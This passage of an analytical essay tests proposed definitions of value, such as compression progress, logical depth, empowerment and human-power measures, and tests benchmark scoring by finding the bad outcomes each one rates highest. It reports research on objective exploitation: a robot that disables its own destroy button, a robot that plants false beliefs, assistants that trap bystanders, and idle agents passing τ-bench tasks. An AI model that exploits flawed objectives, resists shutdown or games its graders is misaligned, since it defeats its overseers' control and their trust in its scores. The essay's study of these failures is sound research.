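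In his paper, Schmidhuber makes a weaker claim than the one Yudkowsky attacks. The agent can also receive external rewards, and Schmidhuber says he is setting aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful. The title of the talk, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported it, also presents compression progress as an explanation of curiosity and art rather than as a complete guide to what matters. The device refutes the claim that compression progress is all that matters, but compression progress could still be a useful drive.

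### Pseudorandom data and Looks's weighting

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses a similar counterexample by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator expands a short random "seed" into a longer sequence that looks random. Suppose it expands a 1,000-bit seed into a 2,000-bit sequence. An agent that can't find the pattern has to store all 2,000 bits. Once it sees the seed, it needs to store only about 1,000, so it has made about 1,000 bits of progress, even though most people would find the sequence boring. Longer seeds would increase the reward without limit.

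Looks points out that this depends on whether computing time counts among the resources used. If it doesn't, the agent doesn't need to see the seed. It can store roughly the first 1,000 bits of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces those bits, so being told the seed saves almost nothing.

Schmidhuber also suggests measuring a program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Looks calculates that the seed would then save only about log n bits, or 10 bits when n is 1,000. But this seems to leave out the stored bits that the search needs to recognise the right seed. Trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds adds about 1,010 to the measure and the stored bits add another 1,000, so the total is no lower than for storing the whole sequence. Seeing the seed therefore still saves nearly 1,000 bits, and the counterexample still holds.

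Looks doesn't rely on unlimited computing time, because the theory is meant for agents with limited resources. He proposes weighting the data instead, so that progress on human faces or the knowledge in books counts but progress on pseudorandom sequences doesn't. This excludes the original device, but much of what counts as valuable now depends on the weights. The weighting may also fail to exclude a similar device that encrypts the same photograph of a face a million times and then reveals the key. Yudkowsky expects similar loopholes to remain whenever designers patch an objective. For example, if they penalise an AI for giving people heroin to make them smile, it may instead alter people's brains to produce natural opiates.

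### Is the fault in the agent's place in the world?

A defender could say that the device exposes a fault in how the agent is embedded in the world, not in the value of compression, because the agent can build the source of its own data. If it could only observe the world and not change it, it would have to find regularities that were already there.

This reply explains why the device is so easy to build, but it doesn't fix the definition. Even an agent that could only choose where to look might ignore the stars and watch someone else's encrypted broadcast, if the station published its keys every midnight. Banning data that the agent makes itself would exclude the device, but it would also exclude painting and dance, which Schmidhuber accounts for by rewarding agents for creating data as well as discovering it.

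The latest version of the theory also fails to exclude the device. Herrmann and Schmidhuber now define interestingness as *expected* compression progress, so that a system can choose what to study before doing the work. They prove that expected progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, which would lead an agent to lose interest in an encrypted stream it had failed to crack. But they consider a new object most interesting when it and the agent's past experience make each other easier to describe, and a key to years of stored data meets that condition. They want to help self-improving systems choose what to learn from, so the example matters only if someone uses their measure to decide what is worth having.

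### Logical depth relative to human history

Instead of rewarding learning, we could value things that take a long computation to produce. The logical depth of an object is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. A string of ones is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest description is little more than the string itself. The solutions to a long series of hard puzzles can be deep.

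In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett argues that depth matches our sense of complexity better than thermodynamic measures do. For example, a human body is more complex than a vat of nitroglycerine but has less free energy. In *Universal ethics*, Delahaye and Vidal treat this kind of complexity as intrinsically valuable, so we ought to preserve and increase it. *Measuring Complexity* objects that depth measures the work needed to produce something rather than its value. If two tools work equally well, the simpler one is usually better.

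A forum post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, tries to connect depth to people. Its author wanted an objective that would stop an all-powerful machine from destroying humanity, and first proposed maximising

f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u).

Here u is a description of the future universe and h is a description of humanity today. D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that already has h. The author expected this to favour a world in which everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. But f is highest when knowing about humanity doesn't help at all to compute the universe, as when nothing human is left. The author noticed during the discussion that the formula was wrong, and a second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, replaced it with

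g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h).

The new formula gives high scores to futures that are much easier to compute from a description of humanity than without one. The table below shows the scores from both formulas for four futures, using made-up units of computing time and a depth of 1,000 for humanity today.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula, f | Second formula, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human life continues | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.8 | 1,000 |
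| Crystals and self-copying machines replace humanity | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0 |
| An archive of humanity, with nobody alive | 1,000 | About 0 | About 0 | About 1,000 |
| The archive, scrambled thousands of times | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.8 | 1,000 |

The second formula ranks human life above the crystals, as the author intended, but it gives the two archives the same score as human life. The author noted in the earlier discussion that D(u/h) is roughly at least D(u) − D(h), so g can't be much higher than D(h), which is 1,000 here. A lifeless archive already reaches that limit, so no future can score much higher than it does.

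The scrambled archive is based on a commenter's objection that the machine would scramble h over and over and fill the universe with the result. The author answered that the result might count as random, and therefore shallow. This reply works if the scrambling destroys most of the information in h. If it preserves the information, the shortest description of the result is still "take h and scramble it 4,000 times", which takes a long time to carry out.

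The author could exclude the plain archive by comparing only futures of equal depth, as the second post does when it compares human life with the crystals. But the scrambled archive is as deep as the human future, so the two would still tie. The author also stresses that the objective only has to keep humanity in existence, not create a utopia, and that h contains human values somewhere. Another commenter replied that the objective then depends almost entirely on h, and that we might as well tell the machine directly not to let h cease to exist. Even that instruction would permit the archive, unless h specifies that the people in it must stay alive.

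### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, propose that intelligent behaviour comes from keeping many futures open. They measure the variety of paths that a physical system might follow from its present state x over a fixed period:

S(x) = −k Σ P(path | x) ln P(path | x).

P is the probability of each path and k is a physical constant. For continuous motion, an integral replaces the sum. A force then pushes the system in the direction in which S rises fastest:

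F = T × (gradient of S),

where T sets the strength of the push.

In one simulation, the force moved a particle to the centre of its box. In another, it made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. In a third, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, freeing a third disc inside. In a fourth, two discs pulled the ends of a string at the same time to bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare the last two results to tool use and cooperation in animals.

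They offer a model of adaptive behaviour, not a definition of value. But if we did treat S as the value of a state, its maximum would be easy to find. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, shows that when motion proceeds in small discrete steps and the full state is visible, S is just the sum of the randomness added at each step. If the random disturbance in one dimension has variance ν, a step adds

½ ln(2πν) + ½.

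The formula has no term for what the system can do with its future, so the noisiest place scores highest. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's model, the noise comes from heat, and the variance of the random force is proportional to temperature. Raising the temperature from 300 to 1,200 kelvin, which is hot enough to melt aluminium, would add ½ ln 4 = 0.69 nats per step, or 69 nats over 100 steps. The television static that earns no reward under compression progress would also score very high under this formula.

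If the noise is the same everywhere, S is the same for every starting state and the force is zero. Kappen points out that the published examples have this kind of noise, so the theory can't explain the behaviour in them. He adds that the entropy has no finite value as the steps become infinitely short. A relative entropy avoids this, but it requires a second set of dynamics for comparison, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify.

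Kappen accepts that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation results, but not the particle or the pole. If we recorded only a particle's position and left its momentum hidden, a step that bounces off a wall could end in the same place as a step away from the wall, so fewer distinct paths would be available near the wall than in the middle of the box. But Wissner-Gross and Freer's paths include momentum, which distinguishes the two steps.

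A defender can also reject S as a measure of value. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the principle as a statement of our ignorance about which path an agent will take, and Ball (2013) notes that the researchers imposed the force on their particles. Both points defend the theory as a model of behaviour, but neither is a reason to think that a state with more possible futures is better. An obvious repair is to count only the variety that an agent can produce by its own choices, which is the idea behind empowerment.

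### When a bad maximum matters

Failing to find a bad maximum is only weak evidence that none exists. *Unforeseen maximum*, another site's version of the Arbital entry, suggests that people tend to search among options that seem normal and attractive to them. That would explain why Schmidhuber thought of art and science but not of encryption. An AI system may search a much larger set of plans, including many that no person would consider.

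We learn more if we can calculate the maximum or check every option. We can use the sum of the compression rewards to work out what the ideal data look like, and the limit on g shows that an archive can match a living civilisation. In the two-room world, we can list all four policies and see that, if the robot starts in room 1, the highest-scoring one delivers no parcels. For a definition that covers whole universes, we usually can't calculate the maximum or check every option.

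If the outcome that a definition rates highest is a bad one, this matters more when the system searches through more plans. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the definition, and the system draws plans at random and picks the one that scores highest. Its chance of finding an exploit is about 1 in 100,000 if it considers ten plans, and over 99.99 per cent if it considers ten million. A definition that works well in early tests can therefore fail after an upgrade that lets the system consider more plans.

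The alignment writer turntrout argues that this danger comes from designing an AI to search all possible plans for the one that a fixed function scores highest. The designers then have to keep the search from exploiting errors in the function, and turntrout would rather build systems that don't work this way. Schmidhuber's curiosity reward can be useful without being a correct definition of value. He cites experiments in which it helped agents collect external rewards faster.

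For a system that searches only a little, we should also check how the definition ranks ordinary options. In the discussion of logical depth, a commenter described two futures that differ only in whether he stubs his toe a minute from now, and saw no reason why the formula would prefer the one where he doesn't. The author replied that humanity can survive many stubbed toes. That is true, but a weak optimiser mostly faces small choices like this, and a formula that ranks them no better than chance would be useless to it even if the outcome the formula rated highest were perfect.

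## Testing definitions of value as choice and control

Causal entropy is highest in the noisiest places because it counts random disturbances along with the agent's own choices. Empowerment counts only the futures that an agent can select by acting. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. In the form given by Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the empowerment of a state s is

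E(s) = max I(A; S′),

where A is the agent's next few actions from s and S′ is the state that follows them. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including at random. Information theorists call such a maximum a channel capacity. Here it is the most that an observer who sees only the later state could learn about the agent's actions.

To turn this into a definition of value, we can say that a state is better the more empowerment the agent has there.

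### The two rooms and the stone

As we saw, the robot's action and the next room can share 1 bit of information when the door works and none when it is locked. Two rooms allow at most 1 bit, so the robot's empowerment is 1 bit with a working door and 0 with a locked one.

Now suppose that "switch" works half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. If the robot chooses "switch" with probability q, it changes rooms with probability q/2. Each attempt to switch leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, so the mutual information is H(q/2) − q, where H(q/2) is the uncertainty about whether the robot moves. The maximum is 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits, at q = 0.4. Choosing the two actions with equal probability would give slightly less, 0.31 bits.

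Taking the maximum matters more when many actions have the same effect. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks all 100 equally often, the mutual information is 0.08 bits. If it picks the last action half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, which correctly reflects its control over which of the two states comes next.

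A stone has no action that changes anything, so its empowerment is 0, as we want. The definition works less well for the other test systems. The table gives each system's empowerment for one step from room 1, along with the mutual information when the system follows its own policy.

| System | Empowerment (bits) | Information under its own policy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Stone with one possible action | 0 | 0 |
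| Robot that always stays | 1 | 0 |
| Best policy for room 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minimiser | 1 | 0 |
| Random chooser | 1 | 1 |

All four robots have the same empowerment because the maximum doesn't depend on what they do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that an empowerment-seeking agent doesn't choose its actions in the way that achieves the maximum. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a joint property of an agent and its surroundings, and as a measure of what is possible, not of reward. The second column, which researchers call effective empowerment, does depend on the policy, but only the robot that tosses a coin gets a positive score. Neither column measures what a system values. Empowerment is more promising for answering the other question, which outcomes are valuable.

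### Ten lamps and a burning room

Suppose a room has ten switches, each wired to its own lamp. The switches can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of light, so they give a person in the room 10 bits of empowerment. Someone in a burning room with an unlocked door and no switches can leave or stay, which is 1 bit. If we rank states by empowerment, being locked in a burning room with the ten switches is better than being in the burning room with the unlocked door.

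A defender could look further ahead. Once the fire has destroyed the lamps and killed the occupant, no choice of switches makes any difference, so empowerment over a longer period favours the unlocked door. This answers the example with the fire, but Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that a longer period doesn't help in general. In their example, an assistant picks one of two settings for a person who has one of four possible goals:

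- **Toggle board.** The person can flip one of seven toggles at each step, or do nothing, but can't reach any goal. Over three steps there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, which is 9 bits.
- **Helpful setting.** The toggles are frozen, but the person can go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or to none. That makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

An assistant that maximises empowerment picks the toggle board, where it can't reach any goal. Counting only final states changes the scores to 6 and 2.32 bits, but the assistant still picks the toggle board. Adding toggles or steps widens the gap between the scores without limit.

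We could try to exclude useless choices by measuring the information between the person's goal and what happens, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation. The toggle board then scores 0 and the helpful setting scores 2 bits. But suppose a machine has two buttons, one for each of two equally likely goals. Each button works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise produces an error, which is the same for both buttons. If someone swaps the wires, the person never gets what she wants, yet goal revelation is 0.9 bits both before and after the swap. Mutual information had the same fault in the example of the relabelled classifier.

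These cases are contrived, and the measures agree better in ordinary ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no labels had been swapped. In 57.8 per cent of environments, the same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation. The states with the most goal revelation were on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. So empowerment is a reasonable guide where every outcome matters to someone, but it becomes less reliable when a system can create outcomes that matter to nobody.

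### Plasticity

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what it later observes. David Abel and colleagues propose a matching measure, plasticity, of how much an agent's observations affect what it later does. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a write-up of a talk by Abel, Hadi compares an agent to a violinist playing with other musicians. Her empowerment is how much her notes influence theirs, and her plasticity is how much she responds to theirs.

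Both quantities use directed information, which measures only how earlier events influence later ones. The information flowing from actions to observations and the information flowing from observations to actions add up to the total information shared by the two sequences. The upper limit on this total depends on the number of possible actions and observations and on the period considered. An agent therefore can't have both quantities at their maximum, but one that is low on both can increase either without reducing the other.

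Plasticity excludes some trivial systems that empowerment doesn't. A robot that always stays put has zero plasticity, and so does one that chooses its moves by tossing coins, because neither responds to anything. In a small experiment with a learning agent that chose between two gambles, plasticity fell as the agent acted more randomly. But a wire that copies its input, with two equally likely inputs, has 1 bit of plasticity, the maximum for a system with two outputs. A lookup table filled in by coin tosses can score as high.

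The result also depends on the period measured. A language model responds to every word in a conversation, so its plasticity there may be high. If we instead measure how much months of use change a model that nobody retrains, the result is zero. Abel accepts that the framework leaves out goals. One could treat reward as a special observation and measure how much the agent responds to it, but he notes that this wouldn't show that the agent's influence serves a goal.

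### Assistants that raise people's empowerment

An AI system that maximised its own empowerment would seek control over its surroundings, including the people in them. Several researchers propose that AI systems should raise people's empowerment instead. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Polani suggested replacing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules based on empowerment, one of which keeps people's empowerment high. This approach is attractive because an assistant doesn't have to know what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't learn this from the person's behaviour alone.

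Yuqing Du and colleagues built assistants of this kind in 2020. According to Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), channel capacity is hard to compute, so Du's group instead used the variance of the final states a person would reach by acting at random. This brings back some of the problem with noise, because an icy floor can spread out the final states without giving anyone more control. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues used effective empowerment and trained a neural network to estimate it from examples of actions and the states that followed, which works in larger environments. Both groups tested their assistants mostly in grids and simple video games.

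Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write code. They reasoned that a programmer typing predictable text has little influence on the result, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They took 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution, and cut each solution off at a random point. They then trained the assistant on the longest continuation from that point whose probability, as estimated by a language model, stayed above a chosen threshold of 2^−η.

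The first test of the assistants used 554 new problems, with another language model as the programmer. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) of its own. On average, it solved nearly three times as many problems with the new assistants as with assistants trained to continue for a set length.

A double-blind study with 18 people compared the assistant with an untrained version of the same model that was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

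| Result | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

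Every difference that Ellis and colleagues tested was statistically significant except the one for relevance. This is good evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less, but weaker evidence for empowerment as a definition of value. The training rule only identifies unpredictable text. Unpredictability sets an upper limit on how much a person's next word can influence the result, but the actual influence may be far lower. A variable's name, for example, is hard to predict but usually doesn't affect what the program does, much like the lamps. The cut-off was also about 80 per cent in the simulations but 6 per cent in the human study, where Ellis and colleagues chose it because people in a pilot study preferred it.

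### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by the goals she could reach. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which she is outside. If V(g) is the probability that she would reach goal g if she pursued it, her power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum is over all the goals she might have. If she can reach either of two goals for certain, W is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she might have any of four goals but would reach each only half the time, W is log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. The robot never guesses which goal she actually has.

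They chose several features of the measure to prevent bad maxima:

| What could go wrong | Design choice |
|---|---|
| The robot offers more options than people can handle | Use a model of human mistakes to work out V |
| People's options depend on luck | Square the probabilities |
| A few people gain power at others' expense | Give extra weight to those with least power |
| People have much power at one time and little at another | Penalise uneven power over time |
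| People can't tell what the robot will do | Assume they expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out, which rewards it for making commitments |
| The robot exploits an error in the measure | Make higher-scoring actions more likely instead of always taking the best one |

The first choice affects how many options a robot offers a person. Suppose a person with k options picks the one she wants with probability e²/(e² + k − 1). With 6 options, she succeeds 60 per cent of the time and has 1.1 bits of power. With 100 options, she succeeds 7 per cent of the time and her power falls to −1.1 bits, although her empowerment rises to 6.6 bits. A robot that maximises W therefore offers about 6 options, while one that maximises empowerment offers as many as it can.

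The last choice in the table only partly protects against errors in the measure. In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, when one action's expected score was twice as bad as another's, the robot was 32 times less likely to choose it. The robot therefore doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action, but if an error in the measure gives a harmful action the highest score, that action is still the most likely one.

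In the experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from part of a small grid. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a robot trained this way can help without guessing a goal, but the grid contained nothing like the lamps.

The list of goals determines whether the measure excludes the lamps. If the only possible goals are being inside and being outside, someone locked in the burning room has log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits however many switches there are, and unlocking the door raises this to 1 bit. If every pattern of light is also a possible goal, the locked room scores about 10 bits again. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw up the list from what language models have learned about typical human goals. That could work, but the judgement about which choices matter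 would then come from the list rather than the formula.

Heitzig and Potham also report effects that people may not want. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach more goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which derives a revised version of the measure from explicit axioms, considers a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most cases the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end its help. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power as measured. That reply assumes the measure is right, which is what a tester is trying to find out.

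### When people's choices conflict

An assistant that gives one person more choices may take choices from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to raise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

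| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left it there.

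Empowerment did better than goal inference in the last two rows, by more than chance would explain. For the last row, Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because the calculation of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random, and so already allowed for its movements. If so, a more accurate model of the bystander might remove the advantage in that row.

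The obvious repair is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals, and someone had to choose to weight the two people equally.

Heitzig and Potham score a group as −Σ 2^(−W), with one term for each person, where W is that person's power in bits. Two people with 1 bit each score −(½ + ½) = −1. If one falls to 0 bits, the score is below −1 however much power the other gains, so a robot maximizing the score won't take away one person's last choice between two options to give the other more power. This prevents the worst trades, but it assumes a strong view about fairness that people who care more about total power may reject.

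### How finely the states are divided

Empowerment depends on which differences between states we count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) specifies them with a "sensor", a rule that selects the parts of the state an agent seeks to control. Salge and colleagues count only the influence that an agent can perceive.

In the two-room world, locking the door removes all of the robot's empowerment. Suppose we divide each room into eight squares and give the robot time to reach any of them. Its empowerment is then log₂ 16 = 4 bits with the door open and log₂ 8 = 3 bits with it locked, so locking the door reduces it by a quarter. With a million positions in each room, the reduction would be about 5 per cent.

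If we distinguish states finely enough, almost anything can look like freedom. A pack of cards has 52! possible orders, so a prisoner with time to arrange one has 226 bits of empowerment. Someone without cards who can travel to any square metre of the Earth's surface has 49. We can avoid this result by treating all orders of the pack as the same state, but we only know to do that because we already know that freedom to travel matters more.

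A defender can reply that every definition needs a description of the world, and that people's senses and ordinary concepts provide a reasonable one. That reply is fair when a person sets the description once and checks the results. Letting the AI system learn its own description is riskier, because a description that inflates the score would make the system's task easier. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find such failures, including failures in the choice of goals and the world model's level of detail.

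### Treating means as ends

People usually want options so that they can choose one. Suppose a passenger on a platform can board any of four waiting trains and has no further choices once she boards. While she waits, she has 2 bits of empowerment. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an assistant rewarded for her empowerment gets a total of 2 if she boards at the first step, and 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 if the trains stay available and she never boards. The assistant can therefore get more reward by distracting her whenever she is about to board.

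Heitzig and Potham's measure is less open to this, because it counts a goal only to the extent that she would actually reach it. If the assistant distracts her every time, V falls and so does her power. Some delay can be useful. In an example from the 2026 paper, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1 per cent. If the robot obeys at once, her capability, which is the discounted probability of reaching the goal, is 0.891. Asking her to confirm once raises it to 0.964, and asking twice gives 0.958, so the robot asks once. This calculation assumes that the robot's objective includes only her present power. If the objective also includes her later power, the robot has a further reason to delay any order that can't be reversed, although it would eventually obey.

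A more general result shows that rewarding a means even slightly can lead to very bad outcomes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes the reward of a state, which is how much a person wants it for its own sake, from its value, which also includes the rewards she expects afterwards. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which is true may keep serving her vegetables when she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

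Their example has three states. In the common state, which has a reward of 0, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the means, which has a reward of −1, and can either stay there or go on to the end, which has a large reward M. From the end it returns to the common state. If the agent always moves on, its average reward per step is

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

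With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, this is 0.97. The worst possible policy is to reach the means and stay there, for an average of −1.

Now suppose the agent maximises a mixture of the true reward r and the value V,

(1 − β)r + βV,

where β is the share of value in the mixture. If we set the value of the common state at 0, the value of the means is 97.1 and that of the end is 99.0. The means is worth almost as much as the end because the hard part, leaving the common state, is over. With β = 0.03, the mixture gives the means a reward of −0.97 + 2.91 = 1.94. An agent that stays there earns 1.94 per step by this measure, while one that keeps moving earns only 1.00. It therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1. The switch happens once β exceeds about 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the best policy under the mixture is the worst one in reality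 if M is large enough and ε small enough.

The theorem covers only this three-state world, but they expect similar failures wherever the states with high reward are hard to revisit and some state with high value but poor reward is easy to stay in. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from people's judgements stayed at the top of the ladder. The passenger on the platform is in a similar position, since she can wait indefinitely but can board only once.

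Such mixtures can arise even when the people giving the judgements make no mistakes. A common way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short histories, ask which they prefer, and assume they add up the rewards within each history. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, notes that people also prefer histories that bring a robot closer to treasure, even if it hasn't reached any. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by the value of the state each leads to, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is the extreme case β = 1. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, the agent then chooses the worst policy whenever M exceeds about 1.01.

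Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy had earlier proposed a fix that learns the reward and the value separately. It assumes that people judge a short history by its rewards plus the value of its final state. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly. In the example with M = 100, a method would have to keep the share of value in the learned reward below about 2 per cent.

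## Scoring do-nothing systems on rewards in use

AI developers already rely on formal definitions of success, such as training rewards, software tests and models that grade other models' answers. We can check these definitions by scoring trivial systems on them. The owner's reward for the parcel robot fails this check, because a robot that never leaves room 1 earns more than one that delivers parcels.

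### Choosing the trivial entries

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To test one, we submit an empty answer, the same answer to every question, random actions, and an agent that takes no action. We score them with the same code as a capable system and compare the results task by task, because an average can hide a group of tasks that anything passes.

Different trivial systems can expose different faults. If 90 per cent of the emails in a test are harmless, a filter that always answers "harmless" is right 90 per cent of the time. Random actions were more revealing than inaction in *AutoPILOT* (2026), which tested agents on video games. An agent that did nothing won no tasks and had an average progress score of 0.027, while one that acted at random won 5.8 per cent of tasks and had an average progress score of 0.258. A progress score of 0.25 would therefore look good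 compared with the idle agent's, even though it is slightly below the random agent's.

We can then use the trivial score as the zero point. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) does this with answers that carry no information, such as an empty string or a constant confidence of 0.5:

gain = (score − trivial score) / (perfect score − trivial score).

An email filter that is right 95 per cent of the time has a gain of (95 − 90)/(100 − 90) = 0.5, so it makes half as many errors as the constant answer.

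### Benchmarks that an idle agent can pass

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench, in which an AI agent serves airline or retail customers. An agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks, a gain of −0.05.

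The idle agent did so well because the benchmark includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The scoring code checks whether the database ends in the right state and, in some tasks, whether the reply contains a required piece of text. An agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, just as an agent that correctly refuses does.

These tasks are supposed to show whether an agent can look up a booking and apply the airline's rules. The idle agent does neither, though it arguably reaches the right outcome. The robot that never moves likewise gets credit for staying in room 1, until we also start it in room 2. Benchmark designers could pair each request that the agent should refuse with one that it should grant, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so that an idle agent would score zero.

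Repeating the tasks doesn't lower the idle agent's score. τ-bench can measure reliability by counting a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of success at each attempt succeeds four times in a row only 24 per cent of the time. The idle agent behaves the same way every time, so it passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks however large k is.

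Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that output all the data it could access. It passed 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the retail tasks, because some tasks only required the reply to contain a short piece of text. In WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, a model-based grader accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". Seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed had flaws in how they judged success, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves. In their checklist, they now ask developers to report the results of trivial agents. They give the example of BIRD, a test of writing database queries, on which an idle agent scored 0 per cent.

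### What developers have fixed

Some newer benchmarks report these tests from the start. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), which covers the finances of construction projects, an agent that did nothing failed all forty tasks, while a reference solution passed them all. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, used a random agent to find faulty checks. Its developers tightened two checks that random responses passed too easily, dropped a third and replaced a fourth. They then ran the random agent ten times on each of ten tasks, and it passed each remaining check less than half the time.

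Repairs to τ-bench have been less complete. *𝜏³-Bench*, an announcement from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, describes corrections to wrong answers and ambiguous tasks, many of them prompted by outside audits. But *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the March 2026 release still scores airline tasks by the final database and any required text. An agent that does nothing therefore still passes any airline task that requires no text and whose correct outcome is an unchanged database. In retail, 112 of the 114 tasks are now set to combine the database check with statements for a model to judge, but only 40 contain any such statements. The other 74 depend on the database alone.

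The old rule is also spreading to new benchmarks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) copied the airline scoring exactly to make its results comparable with earlier ones. A model also judges whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but that judgement doesn't affect the score.

Capable agents can also lose marks for reasonable decisions. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, ran three models four times on each task and found that the written policy allowed more than one answer in seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 passed 32.1 per cent of its attempts at these tasks and 64.5 per cent at the rest. All 12 attempts at one task failed because the models treated a prior change or cancellation as a condition for compensation, which was not a condition in the answer key.

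The new release changed all seven tasks but left the policy as it was. Two tasks depend on the same unclear rule, but the release allows a workaround in one and forbids it in the other. Cao recommends clarifying the policy instead, which would also make the rules clearer for future tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original tasks, and the group also offers a subset of 26 tasks without them. A tester should therefore examine the tasks that capable systems fail as well as those that do-nothing systems pass.

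### Graders that accept empty answers

Developers often use a language model to grade answers that are hard to check by a fixed rule. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave such graders three wrong answers to every question: "Yes", "Sure" and the question itself repeated. Some graders reliably rejected them, but Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, accepted a significant number, even though its grades for ordinary answers agreed fairly well with people's. Ordinary answers are rarely this empty, so agreement with people on them doesn't show how a grader will treat empty ones.

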